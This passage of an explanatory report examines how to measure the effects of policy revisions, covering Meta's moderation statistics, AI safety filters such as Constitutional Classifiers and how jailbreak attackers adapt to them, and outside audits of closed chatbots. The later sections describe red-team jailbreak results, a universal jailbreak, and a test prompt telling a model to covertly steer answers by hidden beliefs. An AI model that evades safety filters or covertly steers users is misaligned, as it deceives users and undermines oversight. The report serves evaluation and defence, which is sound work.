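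The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of accuracy. Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at over 75%. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. If it goes from 30 mistakes in 200 removals to 15 in 100, it has halved its mistakes, but its precision is still 85%.

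Meta later began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram worldwide. By the middle of 2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The apparent improvement on December 2024, when between 80% and 90% of removals were correct, may not be real, because the earlier estimate excluded large spam attacks and may not cover the same kinds of removal. Precision also doesn't measure how many violations Meta misses. The January 2025 rules also changed which removals count as mistakes, so removing a post that calls most migrants thieves was correct in December 2024 but wrong a month later.

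### Six quarters of prevalence figures

Prevalence is the share of content views that go to violating posts. Meta prefers it to removal counts because it includes violations that nobody detected. After January 2025, Meta reported stable prevalence in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
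|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The rewritten hate-speech rules can't explain these figures, because violent and graphic content has its own policy. Meta's explanations for the first half of 2025 are the best evidence that its new approach to enforcement affected what people saw, since it had little reason to blame its own effort to reduce enforcement mistakes unless the connection was fairly clear.

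The measured rate roughly tripled in a year and a half, but Meta doesn't say how much of each change its explanation accounts for. If reviewer training caused most of the jump in the third quarter of 2025, reviewers had previously been missing many violations, and the earlier figures were too low. Having the retrained reviewers label a stored sample from 2024 would make the two periods comparable.

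The newest figures may have a similar problem. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta said that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that found posts its older systems had missed. If AI tools also began labelling the samples in that period, that change could account for some of the fall.

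Meta did not name hateful conduct as an exception in any of these reports, which implies that its prevalence stayed about the same. But Meta had redefined hateful conduct in the meantime.

### The same posts under a narrower rule

Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content, by sampling views instead of posts. Facebook (2019) explained in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* that a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one seen once. Reviewers label the sampled content, and the violating share of the sample is the estimate of prevalence.

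Suppose that in December 2024, 900 of every million views went to posts that broke the old rule, and 300 of those 900 went to posts that the new rule allows. Relabelling the same views under the new rule would cut prevalence from 0.09% to 0.06%. Suppose also that by March newly allowed posts were getting 900 of every million views, because filters no longer removed them, while posts that broke both rules still got 600.

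| Stored sample | Violating under the old rule | Violating under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Views from December 2024 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Views from March 2025 | 0.15% | 0.06% |

A published series that applies each period's own rule would show prevalence falling from 0.09% to 0.06%, even though it rose by two-thirds under the old standard. The apparent fall is the result of a yardstick change, as with OpenAI's compliance scores. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, made a similar argument about Meta's first report after the change, saying that looser rules reduce the number of violations without reducing harm.

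Labelling the December sample under both rules would fill only the first row. It would show how the new definition changed the measured rate for the same posts and audiences, but not whether users became more hateful or whether more hateful posts stayed up. To learn that, Meta would also need to label the March sample under the old rule. Even then, the rise from 0.09% to 0.15% would combine the effects of enforcement, users' behaviour and events in the news.

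A sample of views also contains few of the posts that the old filters removed quickly, so it understates how much content the new rule allows. Meta could correct this by relabelling a sample of the posts it removed in late 2024 under the new rule. If the new rule allowed 30% of those 5.8 million items, the change in definition alone would have reduced removals to about 4.1 million. Weaker detection, fewer mistakes and changes in what users posted would have to explain the remaining fall to 1.2 million. Such an estimate would have at least partly answered Good's question.

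Relabelling at this scale is practical. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Pinterest records which versions of the policy, prompt and model produced each label, and periodically relabels older samples to keep its figures comparable.

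The Oversight Board did something similar on a tiny scale in its immigration decision, where it judged a Polish and a German post under both versions of the policy and reached the same verdicts. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says the January changes did not affect the outcome of any of the 11 cases the Board decided that day. This is very weak evidence that the changes were minor. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, finding no changed outcomes would be compatible with the new rules reversing up to 24% of verdicts. But the Board picks cases that raise difficult questions, and some of the 11 concerned other policies.

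The Board asked Meta to assess how the changes affected vulnerable groups, report to the Board every six months and publish its findings. In a June 2025 update to its page on the *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and would consider whether such reporting was feasible. Meta's human rights report, published in December (Meta, 2025), covers 2024 and leaves out the January changes.

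### Outside studies with their own definitions

Outside researchers can avoid the change in Meta's definition by using their own. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments addressed to members of the US Congress before and after the changes. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that abuse tripled, although the article's summary has "quadrupled". The title of the group's own post applies the larger figure to violent threats, which may explain the discrepancy.

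If the group applied the same criteria to both periods, Meta's new definition can't have caused the increase. But a new Congress and a new president also took office in January 2025, and angrier politics could produce more abuse under any rules. Comments to the same politicians on a platform that had not changed its rules would be a useful comparison. If the researchers collected all the comments at once, Meta had more time to remove the older ones, which would make abuse in the earlier period look less common than it was.

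A test by the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, is less informative about the revision. Its researchers reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram, which did not remove 93% of it. Without the same test from 2024, nobody can tell whether that rate had risen. The 93% also includes both posts that Meta's rules allow and posts that Meta should have removed.

### When a filter chooses what reviewers see

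Measured rates can also change when the rule and the posts stay the same, because a filter often determines which posts reviewers see. Imagine a platform with one million items, 3,990 of which break the rules both before and after its filter is updated. The filter flags 10,000 items before the update and 20,000 after it. In each period, reviewers check random samples of 900 flagged items and 100 unflagged items.

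| | First filter | Later filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items that violate | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 3,200 of 20,000 (16%) |
| Other items that violate | 990 of 990,000 (0.10%) | 790 of 980,000 (0.08%) |
| Violations expected among 1,000 reviewed items | 270.1 | 144.1 |
| Raw violation rate | 27% | 14% |
| Weighted estimate | 0.40% | 0.40% |

The raw violation rate almost halved because the later filter gave reviewers more harmless items. An analyst who looked only at that rate would mistake this reviewer sampling bias for a fall in violations. Meta's January 2025 changes could have had the opposite effect, because a filter that flags only high-confidence violations gives reviewers a higher proportion of posts that break the rules.

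Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias by counting each reviewed item as many times as needed to represent the items like it that nobody reviewed. With the first filter, a flagged item has a 900 in 10,000 chance of review, so it counts as 11.1 items. An unflagged item has a 100 in 990,000 chance, so it counts as 9,900. The expected total is

270 × 11.1 + 0.1 × 9,900 ≈ 3,990

or about 0.4% of the million items. With the later filter, the weights are 22.2 and 9,800, and the total is again 3,990.

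The weighted estimate is right on average but unreliable in any one sample. With the first filter, the 100 unflagged items have a 90% chance of containing no violations, in which case the estimate is about 0.3%. If they contain one, the estimate is about 1.3%. Reviewing 100 flagged and 900 unflagged items instead would reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.11 percentage points. Weighting fails if reviewers see only flagged items, because unflagged items then have no chance of entering the sample.

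Pinterest uses a more refined version of this method. Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for items that have many views or that a classifier considers risky. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the classifier's scores as in samples drawn by views alone. After weighting, a change in the classifier should alter the margin of error but not shift the estimate. When Pinterest updates the classifier, it checks this by calculating the estimate with both the old and new scores.

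It is harder to know how far this applies to Meta. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found Facebook's exact method unclear. Dobi and colleagues note that Facebook has released software for classifier-assisted sampling, but the release doesn't establish how Facebook produces its published figures.

### Retraining, disagreement and blinding

At such low rates, small changes in reviewers' accuracy can look like changes on the platform. Suppose 0.07% of views go to violating posts, and reviewers catch 70% of those violations but wrongly flag one harmless view in 10,000. Measured prevalence is then 0.07% × 0.7 + 0.01%, or about 0.059%. If training raises the share they catch to 90%, measured prevalence rises to 0.073%. This increase of 0.014 percentage points is slightly larger than the rise in bullying and harassment that Meta reported for early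 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed that rise to a spike in such posts in March.

Meta has acknowledged this effect several times, including before the January changes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a reported rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training and says the rise doesn't mean the platform had more of it.

If the reviewers' error rates are known, a standard formula can correct for them:

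true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the share of violations that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of harmless views that they wrongly flag. The difficulty is that *f* must be known very precisely. Checking 10,000 harmless posts would turn up about one false alarm in the example above, far too few to tell whether the rate is one in 10,000 or two. Dobi and colleagues prefer to leave Pinterest's main figure uncorrected and monitor both error rates over time. They also find that in many policy areas, daily changes in prevalence owe less to sampling error than to labelling quality and the mix of topics, so larger samples wouldn't help much.

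Reviewers can disagree about a post even when the policy's wording stays the same. The German post in the Oversight Board's decision said the country needed no more "gang rape specialists" among its immigrants. Most of the Board read this as a claim about immigrants in general, which both versions of the policy forbid. Meta and a minority of the Board thought it might refer only to some immigrants, which both versions allow.

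A relabelling study therefore also needs to measure ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Suppose a second group of reviewers applies the old rule to 1,000 borderline posts and reverses 80 of the first group's verdicts, 40 in each direction. A third group applies the new rule to the same posts and reverses 110 of the first group's verdicts, 80 from violating to allowed and 30 from allowed to violating. The new rule's net effect is 50 fewer violations, because many of the 110 reversals would have happened under the old rule too.

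Reviewers who know that the company wants fewer removals may also become more lenient than the new wording requires. The company could reduce this problem by blinding reviewers. It could mix posts from before and after January, hide their dates, and randomly assign reviewers to one of two rulebooks labelled only A and B. New recruits would suit this test better than experienced moderators, who would recognise the old rules. Some posts would still reveal their dates by mentioning events.

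Posts containing slurs would be a useful check, because Meta did not change its rule on slurs. If reviewers using the new rulebook allow more of these posts, the revision has made them more lenient in general, not only about the claims it newly permits. One possible cause is the policy's new introduction, which says the rules leave room for insulting language in discussions of politics and religion.

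## AI safety filters with written policies: revisions and attackers' responses

A company that revises an AI safety filter's policy can run stored conversations through the old and new versions and compare the verdicts. This works well for ordinary users, most of whom never think about the filter, but attackers try another method when one stops working. A revision therefore changes which attacks the filter will face, and its effect on release day can differ greatly from its effect a few months later.

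### How a policy reaches the filter

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy at run time, so a revision takes effect at once. Internally, OpenAI often runs a similar model, Safety Reasoner, behind a smaller, faster classifier. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses the classifier to pick out relevant content and Safety Reasoner to judge it. If a new rule covers content the classifier doesn't pick out, revising the policy will have little effect until engineers retrain the classifier.

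OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how accurately the models apply several policies at once. An item counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they were built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on a single policy may be much higher than these scores. If each item came with five policies and errors were independent, a filter that got 86% of single verdicts right would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than the safeguard models.

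A revision takes longer to reach the trained filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, whose constitution lists classes of permitted and forbidden content. Engineers have to produce and paraphrase new examples, retrain the filter and choose a score above which it blocks a conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available filter of the same kind. Its constitution has 46 files and 2,940 subcategories, each linked to training records, so engineers could regenerate only the records that depend on a revised rule.

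### Tests that change only the policy text

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a filter will follow a revision. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu under two versions of a policy on hostility between men and women. The revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. A filter that applied the old policy perfectly would still label 80% of the posts correctly under the new one, so evaluators need to measure accuracy separately on the 10,000 posts whose labels changed.

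*PolicyShiftGuard* uses a paired score, which gives a filter credit only if it responds correctly when the policy changes but the image stays the same. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, had an F1 score of 61.0 (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that are correct) but a paired score of 2.4 out of 100. A filter that blocked everything would get an F1 of about 67 on a balanced test without changing its verdict. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a paired score of 50.6. The researchers' own filter reached 72.1 after training on images paired with both policies that permit them and policies that forbid them. *SingGuard* (2026) describes similar training, in which the developers edit a rule and recalculate the correct label each time.

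Deleting a rule is an even simpler test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke a policy and deleted from the policy only the rules it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a filter built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%. If a filter still blocks the content after the rule is deleted, the rule's wording can't have been necessary for the block, because the filter's training or another rule was enough.

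Rewording or reordering a policy's rules can also change verdicts. Reordering lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied models that read a policy and judge whether an agent behaved safely. They measured how often verdicts changed after two kinds of edit, and how often they changed when the same policy was rerun. Moving from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Rewrites that three human annotators had certified as equivalent changed up to about 10% more verdicts than rerunning did. For the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, these rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning did.

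Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about as strongly to harmless rewordings of a policy as to changes in its meaning. Their figures show that a large change of policy has a much bigger effect than a rewording, but a typical revision is much smaller and could easily have no more effect than a rewording. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". Some of that is random variation between runs, but companies that number their policy versions would do better to keep the numbers out of the text that the filter reads.

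A good test also includes cases that the revision shouldn't affect. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited rules without retraining their filter and checked 30 cases whose correct label changed and 30 controls whose label stayed the same. The filter has two outputs. The one that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" was right under both versions of the rules in 21 changed cases and all 30 controls. The one that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" was right in all 30 changed cases but only 24 controls. Testing only the changed cases would have missed its six errors, in which it marked keeping data for 14 days as unsafe even though both the old 90-day limit and the new 30-day limit allowed it.

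### Retraining on part of a constitution

For a trained filter, the equivalent test is to change the constitution, retrain and compare. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar experiment, which left out the list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry. Including the list made the filter over 40% more robust to attacks. The list helped because the researchers were also limiting false alarms. A filter that has never seen examples of harmless chemistry gives many of them high scores, so engineers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, and more attacks then score below it.

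Removing the list also removed the training examples written from it. The same researchers found that filters generally improve with more data, so some of the loss may come from having fewer examples. Replacing the removed examples with an equal number on unrelated harmless subjects would separate this effect from that of losing the list's content. In a second experiment, the researchers dropped one group of permitted topics at a time, and performance fell each time, especially for the filter on the model's outputs.

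Differences between released versions are much harder to attribute. The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Between the two, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, switched to a smaller base model, reset the thresholds and added training data. Narrowing the subject can't explain most of the fall, because a version that used the improved methods but kept the prototype's broader subject refused only about 1.74%. Any of the other changes could have contributed.

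Refusal rates also vary widely between users, which averages don't show. In ordinary chemistry conversations, the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the improved filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

### Fixed attacks and live attackers

The most quoted result for these filters is a fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4%, which Anthropic measured on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A fixed set is useful because both versions face the same attacks. But the researchers chose how many attacks of each kind to include, and live attackers can use a different mix and change it over time.

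Suppose attackers have two methods, A and B. A revision cuts A's success rate from 40% to 5% and leaves B's at 50%. Before the revision, 80% of attempts use A. After attackers notice the change, only 30% do.

| Policy | Attack success when 80% use A | Attack success when 30% use A |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 42% | 47% |
| New | 14% | 36.5% |

The immediate effect of the revision is a fall in attackers' success rate from 42% to 14%, or 28 percentage points. The settled effect, after attackers have adapted, is a fall from 42% to 36.5%, or 5.5 points. Both are effects of the revision, and a company that reports one of them should say which. If every attacker switched to B, the success rate would rise to 50%, higher than before the revision, even though the new policy is no worse than the old one against either method.

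Attackers probably preferred A under the old policy, even though B worked more often, because A took less time. Suppose an attempt with A takes ten minutes and one with B takes an hour. Under the old policy, an attacker succeeds 2.4 times an hour with A and 0.5 times an hour with B. The new policy reduces A's rate to 0.3 successes an hour, so B becomes the better choice. An attacker who switches to B succeeds in 50% of attempts instead of 40%, but has about a fifth as many successes per hour. Success per attempt can therefore rise even when the filter is working, so a report should also give successes per hour of effort.

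Replaying old attacks creates another problem, because attackers developed them against a particular filter. If attackers spend two months finding one filter's weak spots, and engineers then replay those attacks on an equally strong filter with different weak spots, most will fail and the second filter will look much stronger than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers* replayed prompts from its red team (people permitted to attack a system to find its weaknesses) on the improved filters, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. The researchers caution that the red team had never targeted the improved filters.

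### Feedback between a filter and its attackers

Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of response in less hostile settings. In strategic classification, people change what a classifier measures about them to get a better decision. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) gives the example of loan applicants who adjust how much of their credit they use because they know it is an input to a bank's model. Each person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the effort or money the change takes, as the attackers do when choosing between A and B.

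Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalised this to any prediction that influences what it predicts. In their terms, the data depend on the model in use. Let *D*(old) be the mix of attacks that people settle on when they face the old policy, and *D*(new) the mix they settle on under the new one. Let *R*(policy, mix) be the success rate of that mix against that policy. Then

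immediate effect = *R*(new, *D*(old)) − *R*(old, *D*(old)) = 14 − 42 = −28 points

settled effect = *R*(new, *D*(new)) − *R*(old, *D*(old)) = 36.5 − 42 = −5.5 points

Attackers shifted towards B in response to the revision. Reweighting the results to the old mix would remove that shift, so it would recover only the immediate effect and overstate the lasting benefit. Reweighting is a sensible correction for traffic drift that the revision did not cause.

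Developers usually respond to new attacks by retraining, which changes the attacks again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already well fitted to the data its use produces, and they derive conditions under which repeated retraining reaches that point. Filters may not meet those conditions, partly because attackers invent new methods. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) describes a later version of the theory in which the new data also depend on the current data. This version fits attackers, who don't all change their habits at once. If the share of attackers using A fell from 80% to 60% and then to 30%, the overall success rate against the new policy would rise from 14% to 23% and then to 36.5%, so the policy's measured benefit would depend on when it was measured.

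### An unchanged filter under attack

A public test in February 2025 shows how much results can change when the filter stays the same. Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a filtered version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and did not alter the filters during the week. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked for every question.

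If Anthropic had revised the constitution on the fifth day, the revision would have looked like the cause of what happened. Accumulated effort is a more likely explanation, since participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test and an automatic grader gave them feedback. On the third day, Anthropic had also announced prizes of up to $20,000, which could have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep going. The test can't separate the effect of the money from that of the extra time.

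The people in such a test are also a selected group. Anthropic counts as participants only the 339 people who got past at least one question, out of 13,960 who tried. The four successes are 1.2% of the participants and 0.03% of everyone who tried. For the earlier red-team programme, the company counted people as active only if they had made at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. Someone the filters never blocked would therefore not count as active.

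Logs of real attacks have similar gaps. A company mostly learns about the attempts that its filter flags, so successful attacks may never appear in the log. The log therefore depends on the filter, as a platform's sample of posts for review does. If a revision raises the number of attacks caught from 600 in 1,000 to 900, the log will show 50% more attacks even though attackers have done nothing new.

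A revision can make attacks harder and still raise their measured success rate, because attackers who give up disappear from the data. Suppose 100 novices and 20 experts each make one attempt a week, and succeed 10% and 50% of the time. That makes 20 successes in 120 attempts, or 17%. A revision then lowers the two rates to 1% and 40%, and the novices soon stop trying. The experts succeed in 8 of their 20 attempts, so the overall success rate rises to 40% even though the number of successes has fallen by 60%. Publicity can instead bring in new people, as it probably did when users set out to provoke Grok.

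### Comparing two versions fairly

Anthropic has compared several generations of its filters by red-teaming each one. In a 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the target questions.

| Filter system | High-risk weaknesses | Red-team queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Share of live traffic refused |
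|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single filter for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The steady improvement in the fourth column is less certain than it looks. If the final system were no stronger than the previous generation, and each query had the same small chance of finding a weakness, the final system would still do this well about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the prizes and questions for the two-stage filter. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that filter, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Even with far more data, the comparison would not isolate the effect of a revised constitution, because the systems' designs also differed.

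Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original filters' 0.38%. But the 0.38% is an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Measured against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

A fair red-team comparison would give both versions the same underlying model, questions, prizes and hours of effort, and would assign attackers to versions at random. New recruits are best, because experienced attackers bring methods they developed against the old version. The comparison needs several rounds, with time between them for attackers to share what they have learned. The first round then roughly estimates the revision's immediate effect, and later rounds come closer to its effect once attackers have adapted. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026)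 uses similar controls with automated attacks. Its two training runs start from the same filter and have equal budgets, but only one adds new attack strategies between rounds.

Such tests need many queries. At the previous generation's rate of 18.7 weaknesses per million queries, it would take about 2.5 million queries on each version to detect a revision that halved the rate, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. That is more than Anthropic made on all four systems together. Counting partial successes, such as answers to two or three questions, would give more data for the same effort.

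On a live service, a company can randomly assign accounts to the old or new policy during the same weeks, so that publicity and news affect both groups equally. But attackers talk to one another and can open several accounts, so both groups may face the same mixture of methods. If 55% of attempts in both groups used A, the measured difference in the example would be about 19 points, which matches neither the immediate effect nor the settled one. Attackers may also work out which accounts have the weaker filter and concentrate on those. Few companies would accept leaving the weaker version in place for half their users when the filter covers information about weapons.

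Shadow deployment avoids that risk. The second filter scores live traffic but can't block it, as when Anthropic ran its final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 2025. Before a release, engineers can run the new filter in shadow mode alongside the old one and estimate its immediate effect. Afterwards they can swap the two, so that the old filter scores attacks made against the new one. The two periods fill all four cells of the table for methods A and B. But because the shadow filter doesn't block anything, it can't show what an attacker would have tried next if it had.

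Results should also be broken down by time since release. An old policy may have faced a year of attacks when its replacement has faced a week, so it is fairer to compare the first week of each, then the second, and so on. This comparison requires a record of every edit made after release. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more, so successful attacks could rise in the second month because attackers have had more practice or because a rule was loosened.

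## Monitoring a closed model from outside

A company that has two filters can score the same traffic with both. An outsider studying a closed model usually has neither the model's weights nor its system prompt, and can only send questions and save the answers. If the answers to the same questions change over months, the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt, a safety filter, different hardware or a fault in the outsider's own software.

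Outsiders can make three claims about a change in a closed model's behaviour, each needing more evidence than the last. Detection means showing that the answers differ by more than chance would produce. Dating means finding when they began to differ. Attribution means identifying the cause, such as a new line in the system prompt. If a chatbot starts refusing medical questions on a Tuesday, daily testing can detect and date the change, but a new prompt and a new filter might produce the same refusals.

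### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In mid-2023 many users thought GPT-4 had got worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. The paper compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered through its API. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version only 2.4%.

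But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. It found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and concluded that neither could do the task.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. The figures for composites below follow from the other two columns.

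| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version still looks much better, but that may depend on which composites the researchers chose. They drew these numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% overall, the same as the March version. The critics had excluded numbers with any factor below 30, which removes this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, but the critics observed that the model listed possible divisors without dividing by them.

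The code test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that rise could just about be due to chance. The original fall still mattered to anyone whose software ran the answers directly, but it did not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

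The study remains good evidence that behaviour changed. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, while rerunning the same version changed only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). The June version of GPT-4 also no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step about primes, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. OpenAI had not explained what it changed, so nobody outside the company could trace these changes to particular training data or wording. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had deteriorated, but thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

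### Near-daily questions during the 2024 election

Two snapshots cannot show when behaviour changed between them. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT month by month and found that its score on a reading test fell from 58.1 to 48.2 between March and April. Scores shifted again between June and July, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had updated the model around those times.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested far more often in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, widely known as the MIT election study. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, one plain and 21 with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They sent most of them to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, puts the total at more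 than 16 million answers.

Eight of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had no internet access. The researchers connected three of these to Google Search to make three more, and the twelfth was Perplexity's search model. They separated 158 questions whose answers shouldn't depend on campaign news, such as who may vote, from 415 whose answers might. If a model without internet access changes its answers, the change can't come from reading that day's news.

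To compare such varied answers, Cen and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. In the models without internet access, this distance jumped to a new level on three dates and stayed there after each jump.

The researchers could explain only the jump on 2 October, which appeared in GPT-4o alone. They had requested the model by its general name, which OpenAI had just switched from the May version to the August version. They could therefore attribute the jump to the new version, but not to any text that OpenAI may have used in training it.

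The researchers found no clear reason for the jumps on 3 and 24 September. The first is especially odd because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, though not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. The affected models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had requested by a dated version that should not change. Rival companies are unlikely to have altered their models on the same day, so the cause may have been the researchers' own set-up. They switched to a different Perplexity model in that set-up on 3 September.

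The search-equipped copies of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran through different software and did not show the September jump, which also suggests that the set-up caused it. But the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and many of the search-equipped models' answers ended before reaching the point, so the researchers could have missed a real change. Sending the same questions through the same software to an open model with fixed weights would have helped, because any jump in its answers could only have come from the set-up.

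The study also could not have detected most revisions to a chatbot's system prompt, because Cen and colleagues used APIs and supplied their own system prompt, which asked for answers of at most 100 words. They decided against testing the chatbots directly because of question limits and because past chats could influence later answers. If OpenAI had rewritten ChatGPT's instructions on elections that autumn, the study's 16 million answers would probably not have shown it.

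The study also cannot separate the effect of news from other causes when both change together. After Kamala Harris's nomination in August, the models associated Joe Biden less strongly with almost every trait except "incompetent". The researchers caution that this comparison does not isolate the nomination's effect.

### A statistical test for ideological steering

Kröger and Barkett adapted a formal test that an auditor could use to detect attempts to steer a model's opinions. The auditor has GPT-4o write five open-ended questions on a topic such as religion, collects several answers to each from the monitored model, and repeats this later. The test converts the answers to embeddings, averages each batch, and measures the similarity between the two averages.

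To find out how much similarity to expect by chance, the test pools the old and new answers to each question, divides them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. It does this many times and calculates

p = random divisions with similarity no higher than observed / all random divisions

If p is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the system has changed. Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of system prompts, some identical and some with an ideological addition. In the conspiracy experiment, the addition told the model to let its beliefs guide its answers without mentioning them.

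| Addition to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
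| Conservative Christian views | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These detection rates are excellent, but the Grok result is narrower than it looks because all 37 detections involved the same edit, which the researchers wrote by hand and added to xAI's published prompt.

The results don't show that the test detects ideology specifically. Every altered prompt contained an ideological addition and every control was identical to the original, so a test that reacted to any edit would have scored just as well. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. Adding harmless rewordings as controls, as Yang and colleagues did with medical questions, would show how much of the signal comes from the ideological content.

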